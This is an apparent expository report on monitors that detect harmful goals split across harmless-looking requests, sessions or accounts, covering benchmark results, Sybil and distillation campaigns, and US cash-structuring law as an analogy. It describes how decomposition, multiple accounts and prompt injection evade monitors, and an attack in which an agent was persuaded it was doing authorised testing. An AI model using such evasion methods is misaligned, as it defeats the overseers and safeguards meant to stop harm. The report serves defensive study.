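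*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this approach. It introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small language model, carefully prompted to act as a sequential monitor, reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed the reasoning model o3-mini and the guard model Llama Guard 4, and the study reports a 90% cut in cost and a 50% cut in delay. The monitor also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks.

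The study calls this defence "surprisingly easy", and it may be for short conversations, but rereading long ones takes much more computation. For k requests, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 requests in total, unless it can reuse earlier computation. That is 28 for a task of seven requests and 5,050 for a task of 100.

### When a monitor should raise a flag

Pramod and colleagues point out that DecomposedHarm's scoring gives a monitor credit for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged every conversation at the first request would catch every attack, but it would also flag every honest user. Pramod and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark also measures whether the flag comes at the right time.

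The benchmark contains about 6,200 traces, which are records of the messages between a user, an agent and its tools. For decomposition, the researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from DecomposedHarm and had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They then marked a harm window in each harmful trace:

W = [E, O].

E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and O is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one trace, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects passwords from the replies and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 (E) to message 68 (O). A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, while a flag at message 71 would be too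 late to stop the data from being sent.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and first measured how well each one separated harmful traces from harmless ones. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless traces:

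| Monitor | What it judges | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Sequential | The combined intent of everything so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Sequential, action-framed | The agent's current action, in light of everything so far | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extract and evaluate | Relevant quotations from everything so far | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

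The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four, and the one with the best timing placed its first flag inside the window on only about half of the harmful traces. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same traces they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds on separate traces, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

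Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm, so this measure undervalues the monitors where stopping too soon does little harm. But the early flags also show that a monitor can separate the two kinds of trace well without identifying when the agent turned to the harmful goal. That timing matters for grouping requests, because a limit has to count the requests that belong to a task and leave out the ones that came before it.

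The monitors also wrongly flagged agents that refused. The researchers made copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. On most models, the action-framed monitors flagged 28–48% of these copies, well above the intended 10%, although the agents had done nothing wrong. The sequential monitor typically scored the refusal message itself 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because the conversation sounded harmful. In Case 3, a monitor with this fault could count the refused $900 order as a completed purchase.

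Language models wrote the traces and marked where the harm began. When a second model marked 40 of the traces, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them, so some of the timing errors may come from the labels.

### Finding the parts in separate sessions

A sequential monitor needs all the requests to be in one conversation. If a user starts a new session for each part, as in DecompBench, the monitor reads only one part at a time. To judge the parts together, it must first find them among the user's other requests.

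Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a way to detect a harmful goal spread across harmless-looking requests, using a benchmark called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Their monitor keeps a buffer of a user's 30 most suspicious requests rather than the 30 most recent, because a user could push a harmful request out of a list of recent ones by sending 30 harmless ones after it. A guard model scores each request separately, and a new request enters the buffer only if it scores higher than one already there. A second model then reads the whole buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

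With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 when scoring individual requests to 0.86 when scoring users with a buffer. With a smaller guard model that the researchers had trained on similar attacks, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the benefit depended on a model that could reason about the requests together.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was much weaker. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful cases, and with one harmful request in every 1,000, precision was 0.3% when the monitor judged requests separately and 13.9% with the buffer. Even with the buffer, about six out of seven flags were wrong. (A later section explains the arithmetic of rare events.) These results come from models released in 2024, and newer ones may reason better about a buffer.

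Later work has used newer models. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what a user has obtained instead of what the user has asked for. Experts first break each harmful goal into the components it requires. A language model then reads the agent's outputs in session j and produces a list vⱼ of ones and zeros that records which components they contain. The system combines the lists with a logical OR:

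V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ.

Once any session has produced a component, that component's entry in V stays at 1. Magnet flags the user when V contains a large enough share of the components for any one goal. In 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that used the same underlying model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but judged each session separately caught 44.6%. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm. Magnet can also recognise only goals that an expert has listed in advance.

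A model can still miss attacks spread across sessions when it has the complete history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read every message from all sessions in order. Both caught only about half as many attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the full history fitted easily into the model's context window. A monitor that kept 50 selected messages had a smaller drop. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets and models from one company, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact ranking.

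Liao and colleagues search past requests by purpose. Ordinary embeddings do this poorly because parts of one task may share little wording, so the researchers trained a small embedding model on pairs of requests from the same task. When they reworded the requests, the model's ten best matches contained 65% of a task's other parts on average, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose model they tested. In a collection of 50,000 real chat requests, the model's top match was correct in about 96% of searches. This fell to 77% when the researchers added five requests per search that looked similar but served other goals.

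Even after finding the requests that belong together, it can be hard to work out what they are for. Liao and colleagues gave four guard models a request together with five others known to come from the same task. The best model recognised only 78% of the harmful tasks.

All of these methods rely on the requests coming from the same account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a standard monitor caught nearly all split tasks within one context but only about 20% when the parts came from separate accounts. The next section covers this problem.

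### Why requests alone cannot reveal a purpose

A more basic objection to the purpose criterion applies even to a perfect monitor with a complete history. Suppose two people send the same set of requests, but one has permission to test a company's security and the other plans to break in. A monitor that judges only the requests must give both people the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model would not help, because the requests don't contain the information that distinguishes the two people.

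*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs each question with a harmless scenario and a malicious one. One question is about lighting a fire without matches, a normal part of survival training, but in the malicious scenario the person wants to burn evidence of a crime.

The argument proves that some errors are unavoidable, but it doesn't show how many. Some combinations of requests may have almost no innocent use, in which case a monitor can infer the purpose with confidence. The high AUC values above don't establish that most harmful tasks are like this, because the harmless traces in those tests contain different requests from the harmful ones. The tests therefore don't measure how well monitors perform when the same requests could serve either goal. Liao and colleagues found that accuracy fell with look-alike requests, which suggests that such cases are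 considerably harder.

A monitor can do better only by using information beyond the requests, and there are three main candidates.

**Declared purpose.** The person responsible for an agent can state its purpose in advance. In Azarafrooz's benchmark, each agent has a short policy that defines its permitted scope and prohibited actions. For example, an agent that manages software deployments may act only within its written procedures and needs approval before touching live systems. This makes the monitor's task easier, because it can compare each action with the policy instead of guessing at motives.

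A declaration is only useful if the requester can't write or change it, which rules out the purpose descriptions that agents write in AIP's tokens. Isak and Dressman warn that a user can make almost any request sound innocent, for instance by calling it research for a class. A declaration can also be too broad, as with "support the business", which every request fits.

**Context.** The requester's job, earlier work and existing permissions can distinguish the security tester from the burglar, but a monitor must get these facts from a reliable record. Azarafrooz describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out about 80–90% of an intrusion. Over many sessions, the attackers had convinced the agent that it was doing authorised security testing. A signed authorisation from the target company would have been much harder to fake than their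 claims.

Liao and colleagues caution that a monitor may retrieve unrelated requests from a user's past and combine them into a harmful goal the user never had. Storing and searching users' past requests raises questions of privacy and consent, although a company that monitors its own procurement agent already keeps most of the relevant records.

**Observed actions.** An agent's actions are harder to disguise than a description of them. Pramod and colleagues also tested their monitors on prompt injection, in which an agent follows malicious instructions contained in an email or web page. The sequential monitor that judged the conversation's combined intent had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. When the same monitor judged the agent's actions, its AUC was 0.985, and its AUC on decomposition fell by less than 0.01.

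But actions can be as ambiguous as requests. Copying a login page could be part of a website migration or a phishing attack. The decisive action may also come last, when it's too late to prevent the harm, or happen where the monitor can't observe it. In the attacks that Liao and colleagues study, the user combines the agent's answers outside the system.

Of these, a declared purpose is the most useful for enforcing limits inside a company, because the company controls both the declaration and the records behind it. The company can then check the agent's actions against the declared purpose.

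### A harmless goal and an evaded limit

Case 2 fits the formal definition of decomposition. Let h be "spend $500 or more on one purchase without approval". The three $450 orders achieve h together, but none does alone. The goods are harmless, however, so most of the monitors above would have nothing to flag.

The orders would probably never enter the buffer of suspicious requests, because each is routine and would get a low score. An expert would have to list the evasion as a goal for Magnet, and even then Magnet would combine the sessions incorrectly for this purpose. It uses a logical OR, which ignores repeats, so three orders for the same item count as one component (1 ∨ 1 ∨ 1 = 1). This makes Magnet resistant to users who flood it with duplicates, but enforcing an approval rule requires the sum of the three amounts.

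A sequential monitor could in principle do better if its instructions included the approval rule. Azarafrooz's policies already prohibit some actions without approval, so a monitor's rules can cover more than obvious harm. But the studies above tested monitors on attacks, not on ordinary split purchases, so they provide little direct evidence about Case 2. Monitors that did well on decomposition were close to useless against prompt injection until the researchers changed what the monitors judged, so success at recognising harmful goals may not carry over to recognising evaded limits.

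A company can avoid relying on this ability by dividing the work. A language model, or preferably a record, determines which orders serve the same purpose, and an ordinary program adds them up:

total(p) = the sum of the amounts of all orders with purpose p.

If a new order would bring total(p) to $500 or more, it goes to a manager, as the second order in Case 2 would. The program doesn't need to decide whether anything suspicious has happened.

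This approach also avoids much of the objection that purposes can't be determined. A split purchase involves two purposes, what the goods are for and why the agent ordered them separately. It may be impossible to establish why the agent split the order, but the approval rule applies whatever the reason. The company therefore only needs to know what the goods are for, which an employee's purchase request usually records.

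Purposes can also be broad or narrow. A chair may be for a meeting room, which is part of a new office, which is part of the company's expansion. If the program adds up all orders for the expansion, nearly every purchase will need approval. If it treats each chair as having its own purpose, no total will ever reach $500. In Case 5, the two departments' $450 orders have separate purposes at the department level but the same purpose at the company level.

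The correct level depends on what the limit is meant to control, so a monitor can't determine it from the requests. The finance department has to choose it, for example by counting each line of a purchase request as one purpose. If a manager lists the expected purchases in advance, each line can have its own amount. When the agent needs something unlisted, a language model can suggest which line it belongs to. Adding a new line should require a person's approval, because each new line's total starts at zero.

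## Same actor: many accounts controlled by one party

Under the actor criterion, requests belong together if the same person or organisation controls the accounts that send them. Each new account starts with every total at zero, so extra accounts multiply a limit just as extra task identifiers do. A new account usually also has a new root grant, so lineage doesn't connect it to the old account, and a monitor that checks one user's history covers only part of the work.

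Limits per account work only if accounts are expensive or hard to get. In a 2026 article on fraudulent sign-ups, the identity software company Okta describes a reseller that collects accounts that come with free credit and charges its customers 5–15% of the official price for AI models. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud service gave new accounts $100 of credit and offered another $100 for completing certain activities. At the reseller's prices, $200 of credit would sell for $10–30, so the reseller profits only if a new account costs less than that.

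### Identity without a central authority

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. The paper examines networks in which computers share work with strangers and no central authority vouches for anyone. An identity in such a network can be as simple as a code derived from a cryptographic key, and one computer can create any number of keys. A signature can prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys have different holders.

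A participant can test newcomers directly by setting a task that one computer couldn't do for many identities at once, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. It can also accept newcomers for whom a certain number of existing members, q, will vouch. Douceur proved how far each method can fail:

| How participants check newcomers | False identities an attacker can create |
|---|---|
| Test everyone at the same moment | As many as the attacker's resources cover: 1,000, with 1,000 times the minimum |
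| Test newcomers at different times | No limit, because the same resources can pass each test in turn |
| Accept anyone with q vouchers | No limit, once the attackers control q identities |
| Accept anyone with q vouchers, without coordinating the tests | At least the number of honest members divided by q: 20, with 1,000 members and q = 50 |

Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are possible unless three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He argues that no large network can meet these conditions.

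The proof does not apply where a trusted authority exists. A company that runs its own procurement agents can be that authority, since it can give each agent one registered identity and stop agents from creating more. A public AI service has only partial substitutes, such as email providers, phone companies and card issuers. Douceur urges caution about such authorities because they may change for unrelated reasons. One storage system of the time identified computers partly by network address, and a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the central control the system relied on. Disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards similarly weaken sign-up checks.

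### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts

The largest published examples involve distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service. According to the report, they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax collected over 13 million of those exchanges.

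Anthropic linked the accounts through their network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing.

Identifying who runs a group of accounts takes more evidence than showing that the accounts work together. Anthropic attributed accounts to specific companies using further details, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and activity that fitted MiniMax's product roadmap. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution, but it competes with the companies it names, and its report describes the evidence without including the underlying records.

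Banning accounts one at a time did not end the campaigns, because new accounts replaced the banned ones. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a much larger campaign. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

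A daily cap on each account could have slowed this campaign, but it would have done little to slow another in the same report. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, well within the range of ordinary use.

Since the bans, Anthropic has tried to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. This makes banned accounts harder to replace, but a wrong attribution could affect thousands of accounts.

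Accounts are harder to link when they are with different companies. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the same four companies and two others of spreading their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. If one route stops working, software automatically switches to another. The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their records. They also suggest checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers would be a poor response to weak evidence, since an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why.

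The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's attribution, but it may not be fully independent, because AI companies hold much of the relevant data and may have supplied it to the agencies.

### Repeat sign-ups at AI companies

Many people open extra accounts just to get another free trial. Stripe, which processes online payments, has data on this from its AI company customers. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*, a Stripe speaker says about 7% of sign-ups at these companies come from people who register repeatedly under new identities to claim new-user credit.

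Stripe's *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle* gives a higher figure of one in six, but that figure is broader because it counts registrations by bad actors Stripe already knows. They may have abused other businesses in other ways, such as by running up a bill and not paying it.

The problem seems to be growing, though it is hard to tell how fast. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that such abuse had more than doubled in six months. These figures may use different measures, and better detection would also raise Stripe's count. Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports that Radar, Stripe's fraud-prevention product, blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups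 for eight AI businesses in one month. Stripe sells Radar, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

One customer's results suggest that unwanted accounts can be a large share of the total. Fortune reports that after this customer blocked fraudulent accounts, the proportion of its potential customers who went on to pay rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, blocking removed 22 of every 25 potential customers, though some of those 22 may have been honest people who would never have paid.

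Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends link analysis when each account looks clean on its own. The method links accounts that share details, such as a device or a payment card, and examines the linked group. But links can form long chains. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, the analysis may put A and C in one group although they have never met. A university network could join thousands of students this way.

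### Looking for related work across accounts

Metadata may be missing or misleading, especially when requests come through a proxy service. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues that tested work split between accounts also built a monitor that looks for links in the work itself. For each new request, the monitor takes four steps:

1. A small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
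2. The monitor computes the conversation's embedding, e, and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations, cⱼ. It chooses the cluster with the highest value of e · cⱼ. If even the highest value is below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster.
3. The cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and discards exact duplicates.
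4. If the evidence is strong enough, a second check compares the new request with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

The second check runs if the new request has a high score, but not high enough for the monitor to refuse it immediately. It also runs if the cluster holds enough conversations above a minimum score and their combined score passes a threshold. Several mildly suspicious conversations from different accounts can therefore trigger the check even if none would do so alone.

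The second check uses the same small model as the first but has the advantage of reading conversations from several accounts together. The model is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one session.

The design is fast because the monitor compares each request with the clusters instead of with every past conversation. If a service had a million past conversations in 5,000 clusters, each new request would need 5,000 comparisons. Few requests go on to the second check, so about 99% of traffic is handled nearly as quickly as with an ordinary monitor. The remaining 1% can take noticeably longer.

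To test the monitor, the researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among honest conversations from coding agents and web assistants. With 100 honest conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing a request in 1.47% of honest conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. A more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of attacks and stopped them after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2, by the study's measure, but it also interfered with 4.30% of honest conversations. That would be about 1,170 interruptions in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 honest conversations.

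Detection was better with only ten honest conversations for every harmful one. The monitor caught 81.1–87.2% of attacks, compared with 75.0% for a standard monitor, at false-alarm rates of around 2–3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the busier stream because the false-alarm rates differ, but the study reports that the monitor's advantage narrows as honest traffic becomes very large.

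The monitor works only if related pieces of an attack collect in the same cluster. In a busier stream, more harmless conversations are likely to land in that cluster, leaving the second check with more to sort through. More harmless clusters will also pass any fixed threshold by chance. The operator can raise the threshold to avoid these false alarms, but the signals from a real attack may then be too weak to trigger a review.

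Six testers who knew how the monitor worked also spent two months attacking it, which led to two improvements. Early versions kept ambiguous conversations for too long and raised too many false alarms, so the final version ranks the stored evidence and uses only the most suspicious items. Related work sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the monitor now checks several of those too. In the tests, the monitor became more likely to flag an attacker when more related activity had built up across sessions. This was true even for ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because the testers reused similar attempts under different accounts.

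### When honest users look coordinated

Honest people also send similar requests from separate accounts. A class of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may run the same script from several accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied how much this limits a monitor that can use only the requests.

The study added 50 simulated distillation accounts to real chat traffic and looked for accounts whose requests shifted towards the same topics. On 17 weeks of data not used to design the monitor, three versions of it caught campaigns based on a mathematics dataset in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But accounts' topics can also move together for legitimate reasons. During development, honest groups that used three or ten accounts to test a model on mathematics questions triggered one version in 79–80%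 of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

As with purposes, a monitor must give the same verdict on requests that look the same, and a short calculation shows how much this limits detection. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, an honest group sends requests with exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign. If the monitor detects the campaign with probability d, it must also flag the honest group with probability d. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least π × d. If the operator will accept a false-alarm rate of no more than α, then

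d ≤ α / π.

If such a group is present in 20% of weeks and the permitted false-alarm rate is 1%, a monitor that relies on requests alone can catch at most 5% of campaigns.

Moonshot's forwarded requests could be a real example, since they came from ordinary customers. If an account that forwards requests has the same pattern as the customers behind it, a monitor can't use the requests to tell them apart. Khilar did not test this, and forwarded traffic may differ in other ways, for example by mixing many people's conversations in one account.

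Another difficulty is that the simulated accounts made up 14–50% of accounts in the main tests, far more than they would on a large public service. When their share was 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

Monitoring requests was much more useful when combined with metadata. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96–100% of the total, although the test assumed that the campaign's size was known and used favourable thresholds. A provider could use a shared payment card to find the first few accounts and then look for others doing similar work.

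### One actor, many tasks

Proof that one party controls two accounts doesn't show that both are working on the same task. For example, a consultant may keep a separate account for each client. These accounts should count together toward a limit of one free trial per customer, because that limit applies to the customer. They should stay separate under an approval rule that adds up the parts of a purchase, unless the purchases are related.

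One task can also involve several actors. Two companies' agents might each order half the equipment for a shared office, and linking accounts by owner would not reveal the total. The monitor by Brown and colleagues can handle such cases better because it groups conversations by content, not by account owner. However, it will also group strangers who are doing similar work. This does little harm if the grouping only prompts a closer look, but it would be a serious error if the system counted all their requests against one limit.

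Even a single account can represent several actors if a reseller shares it among customers. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A monitor that treated each account as one actor could combine requests from several customers and infer a goal that none of them had.

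An honest reseller could tag each request with a stable code for the customer, so the AI provider could keep separate counts without learning anyone's name. The provider would still have to trust the reseller, which could invent customers to get more allowances. The reseller would in effect be another authority of the kind Douceur warns about, so the provider should also cap the reseller's total.

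### What identity checks cost

Requiring official documents is the most direct way to make it harder for one party to open many accounts. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for government identification and a live selfie. Anthropic's September report says that its systems can also require a check when they detect signs of abuse, and that it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but detection mistakes then affect who has to hand over sensitive documents. People without suitable documents may lose access.

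Checking identity documents doesn't establish who is using an account. The proxy services in Anthropic's report created accounts with false identities, and a real person can pass the check and then sell the account. The check also links only accounts opened under the same name, so an organisation could get 50 unlinked accounts by asking 50 employees to open one each.

Okta recommends passkeys, which are sign-in credentials tied to a device or its owner's keychain. It says it has not yet seen them used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. This may be partly because few sites require them at sign-up. Okta, which sells passkey support, acknowledges that they won't stop a determined person from creating an account. A passkey proves control of a key, and one person can control several, as in Douceur's networks. Passkeys could still be worthwhile if they make automated sign-ups too expensive.

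A service can also use money to limit how many accounts one party opens. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* suggests asking for a payment method or another check before a free-trial user can run agents, which may use a lot of computing power. A refundable deposit would be a stronger check because the money stays tied up while the account is open. An attacker can't reuse it for the next account, as they could with the computing power in Douceur's puzzles.

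The deposit may have to be large, though. Let v be what an abuser gains from an account, c the cost of opening it, p the chance of losing the deposit and D its size. Abuse stops paying when

c + pD ≥ v.

If a reseller earns $30 from an account that costs $2 to open, and loses the deposit 30% of the time, the deposit D has to be about $93 to cancel the profit. Many honest people wouldn't put down $93 to try a product, and those with little money would find it hardest. Someone paying with stolen cards would risk none of their own money.

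Device and network signals need no action from the user, so they are convenient but also easy to collect without people noticing. They work badly for people who share a computer or a connection, such as families, students and office workers. Okta notes that abusers can route traffic through ordinary home connections, so blocking those addresses risks blocking the households too. It also reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones but planned to remove it after developing other methods. A time zone is very weak evidence against any one user because so many honest users share it.

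No single signal is reliable enough to justify closing an account, and Khilar recommends that a person review alarms before any enforcement. Meanwhile, a service could respond in proportion to the evidence, first making suspicious accounts share one free allowance without restricting their paid use, then asking for identification only if the accounts keep multiplying. Someone mistakenly linked to a stranger would lose part of a free trial and could ask for a correction. Such corrections matter more when companies share signals, because one company's mistake could affect how all the others treat that person.

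### Agents inside one company

A company has an easier job than a public service because it issues its own accounts. It can register each procurement agent under a responsible department and have its gateway reject orders from unregistered agents. It should also prevent agents from opening accounts with suppliers, since orders through those accounts might bypass the gateway.

This register helps in Case 3, where a new agent resubmits a refused $900 order under a new identifier. Even if the new agent has a fresh root grant, the register may show that both agents belong to the same department. The system can then search that department's refusals and compare the purchase request and the category of goods. A shared department alone would be weak evidence, because the department may have dozens of other orders in progress. If a colleague in another department asks a different agent to place the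 order, two actors are pursuing one task. The register doesn't link them, so only the purchase request or the goods can connect the orders.

In Case 5, the signals used to detect fraudulent accounts would strongly link the two $450 orders, because both come from the same company and procurement agent, probably with the same payment card and over the same network. These links are correct and matter for the daily cap, but the approval rule still has to treat the orders as separate purchases. Treating each department as a separate actor would separate these two orders, but it wouldn't help if one department needed the same item for two unrelated projects.

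## Bank deposits split to avoid reporting: what structuring law shows

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and some customers try to avoid this by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. Lawmakers, courts and auditors have worked on this problem for decades, so there is a record of how different rules against splitting perform.

The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 because criminals were using banks to move money. A bank that receives $12,000 in cash still accepts the deposit but also files a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

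Two laws are meant to stop people from splitting deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. An aggregation rule requires banks to add up a customer's transactions, whatever the reason for them, and a criminal offence called structuring covers anyone who arranges transactions to avoid a report.

### Adding up a day's cash

*§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. Cash in and cash out have separate totals, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal don't trigger a report.

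The words "on behalf of" tie a transaction to the person behind it rather than to whoever carries the cash, much as lineage ties a sub-agent's request to its root grant. The bank doesn't have to find every connection, but it can't ignore one it knows about. In one ruling, FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer business on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both, and under the rule that is enough to require a report.

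Deciding who counts as one person can be harder. FinCEN also considered a man who was the main owner of three companies that all paid their employees from the same account. It said the answer depends on all the facts and did not treat common ownership as decisive. In later guidance, FinCEN noted that this ruling concerned an owner who regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses.

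### The same deposits under both devices

A customer can avoid the aggregation rule by waiting until the next day or using another bank, but the structuring offence covers both. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. FinCEN's regulations define structuring to include transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The offence applies even if the money was lawfully obtained. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's text of the statute.

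Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $52,000 in cash over a week:

| Day | Deposits | Does a bank file a currency report? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of First Bank | Yes, for $11,000 |
| Tuesday | $9,000 at First Bank | No |
| Wednesday | $9,000 at First Bank | No |
| Thursday | $6,000 at First Bank and $6,000 at Second Bank | No |
| Friday | $7,000 from the owner and $4,000 from an employee, both at First Bank | Yes, for $11,000, if the bank knows that the employee is acting for the owner |

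The aggregation rule leads to reports on $22,000 but not on the other $30,000. Tuesday's and Wednesday's deposits fall on different business days, and Thursday's deposits are at two banks, neither of which knows about the deposit at the other.

The banks would file the same two reports whatever the owner's reason for choosing these amounts. If the owner chose them to avoid reports, the structuring offence could cover all $52,000. This includes Monday's and Friday's deposits, even though the banks reported them, because the offence covers attempts. But if the owner kept the deposits small because their insurance covers only $10,000 of cash per trip, none of the deposits is an offence.

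### What Ratzlaf had to know

Because the offence depends on purpose, courts had to decide what a person must know to be guilty. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, but not a cashier's check. It then sent him to nearby banks in a limousine with an employee.

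Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one check each, but they cancelled the purchases when the banks told them this would require a report. Each bank could therefore aggregate the purchases made there, but could not connect them to purchases at other banks.

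Ratzlaf admitted splitting the transactions to avoid reports. But criminal penalties then applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and he argued that the government had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Most federal appeals courts had rejected this argument. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, the disagreement among them began with a 1993 decision that departed from the rest.

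The Supreme Court voted 5–4 in Ratzlaf's favor. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the offence already required a purpose of avoiding reports, so "willfully" had to add a further requirement. She also argued that structuring isn't always sinister. Someone might make small deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or to hide money from a former spouse. The law also allows some splitting. In an example from an 1873 case, a person could lawfully avoid a tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10.

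Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that ignorance of the law is generally no defence. He argued that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and that it is not innocent to deprive the government of information it is entitled to. He warned that the majority's rule would make most prosecutions difficult. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

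Congress sided with the minority and removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. The government must now prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid those reports, but not that the person knew structuring was a crime. The business owner in one of Ginsburg's examples, who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, would therefore be committing an offence today.

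### How much evidence each response requires

Banks also file suspicious activity reports, which can alert investigators to structuring that the aggregation rule misses. A report does not accuse the customer of a crime, so it requires less evidence than a seizure or a conviction:

| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | The bank knows that one person's cash in, or cash out, exceeds $10,000 in a business day |
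| Suspicious activity report for structuring | The transactions total at least $5,000, and the bank has reason to suspect an attempt to avoid reports |
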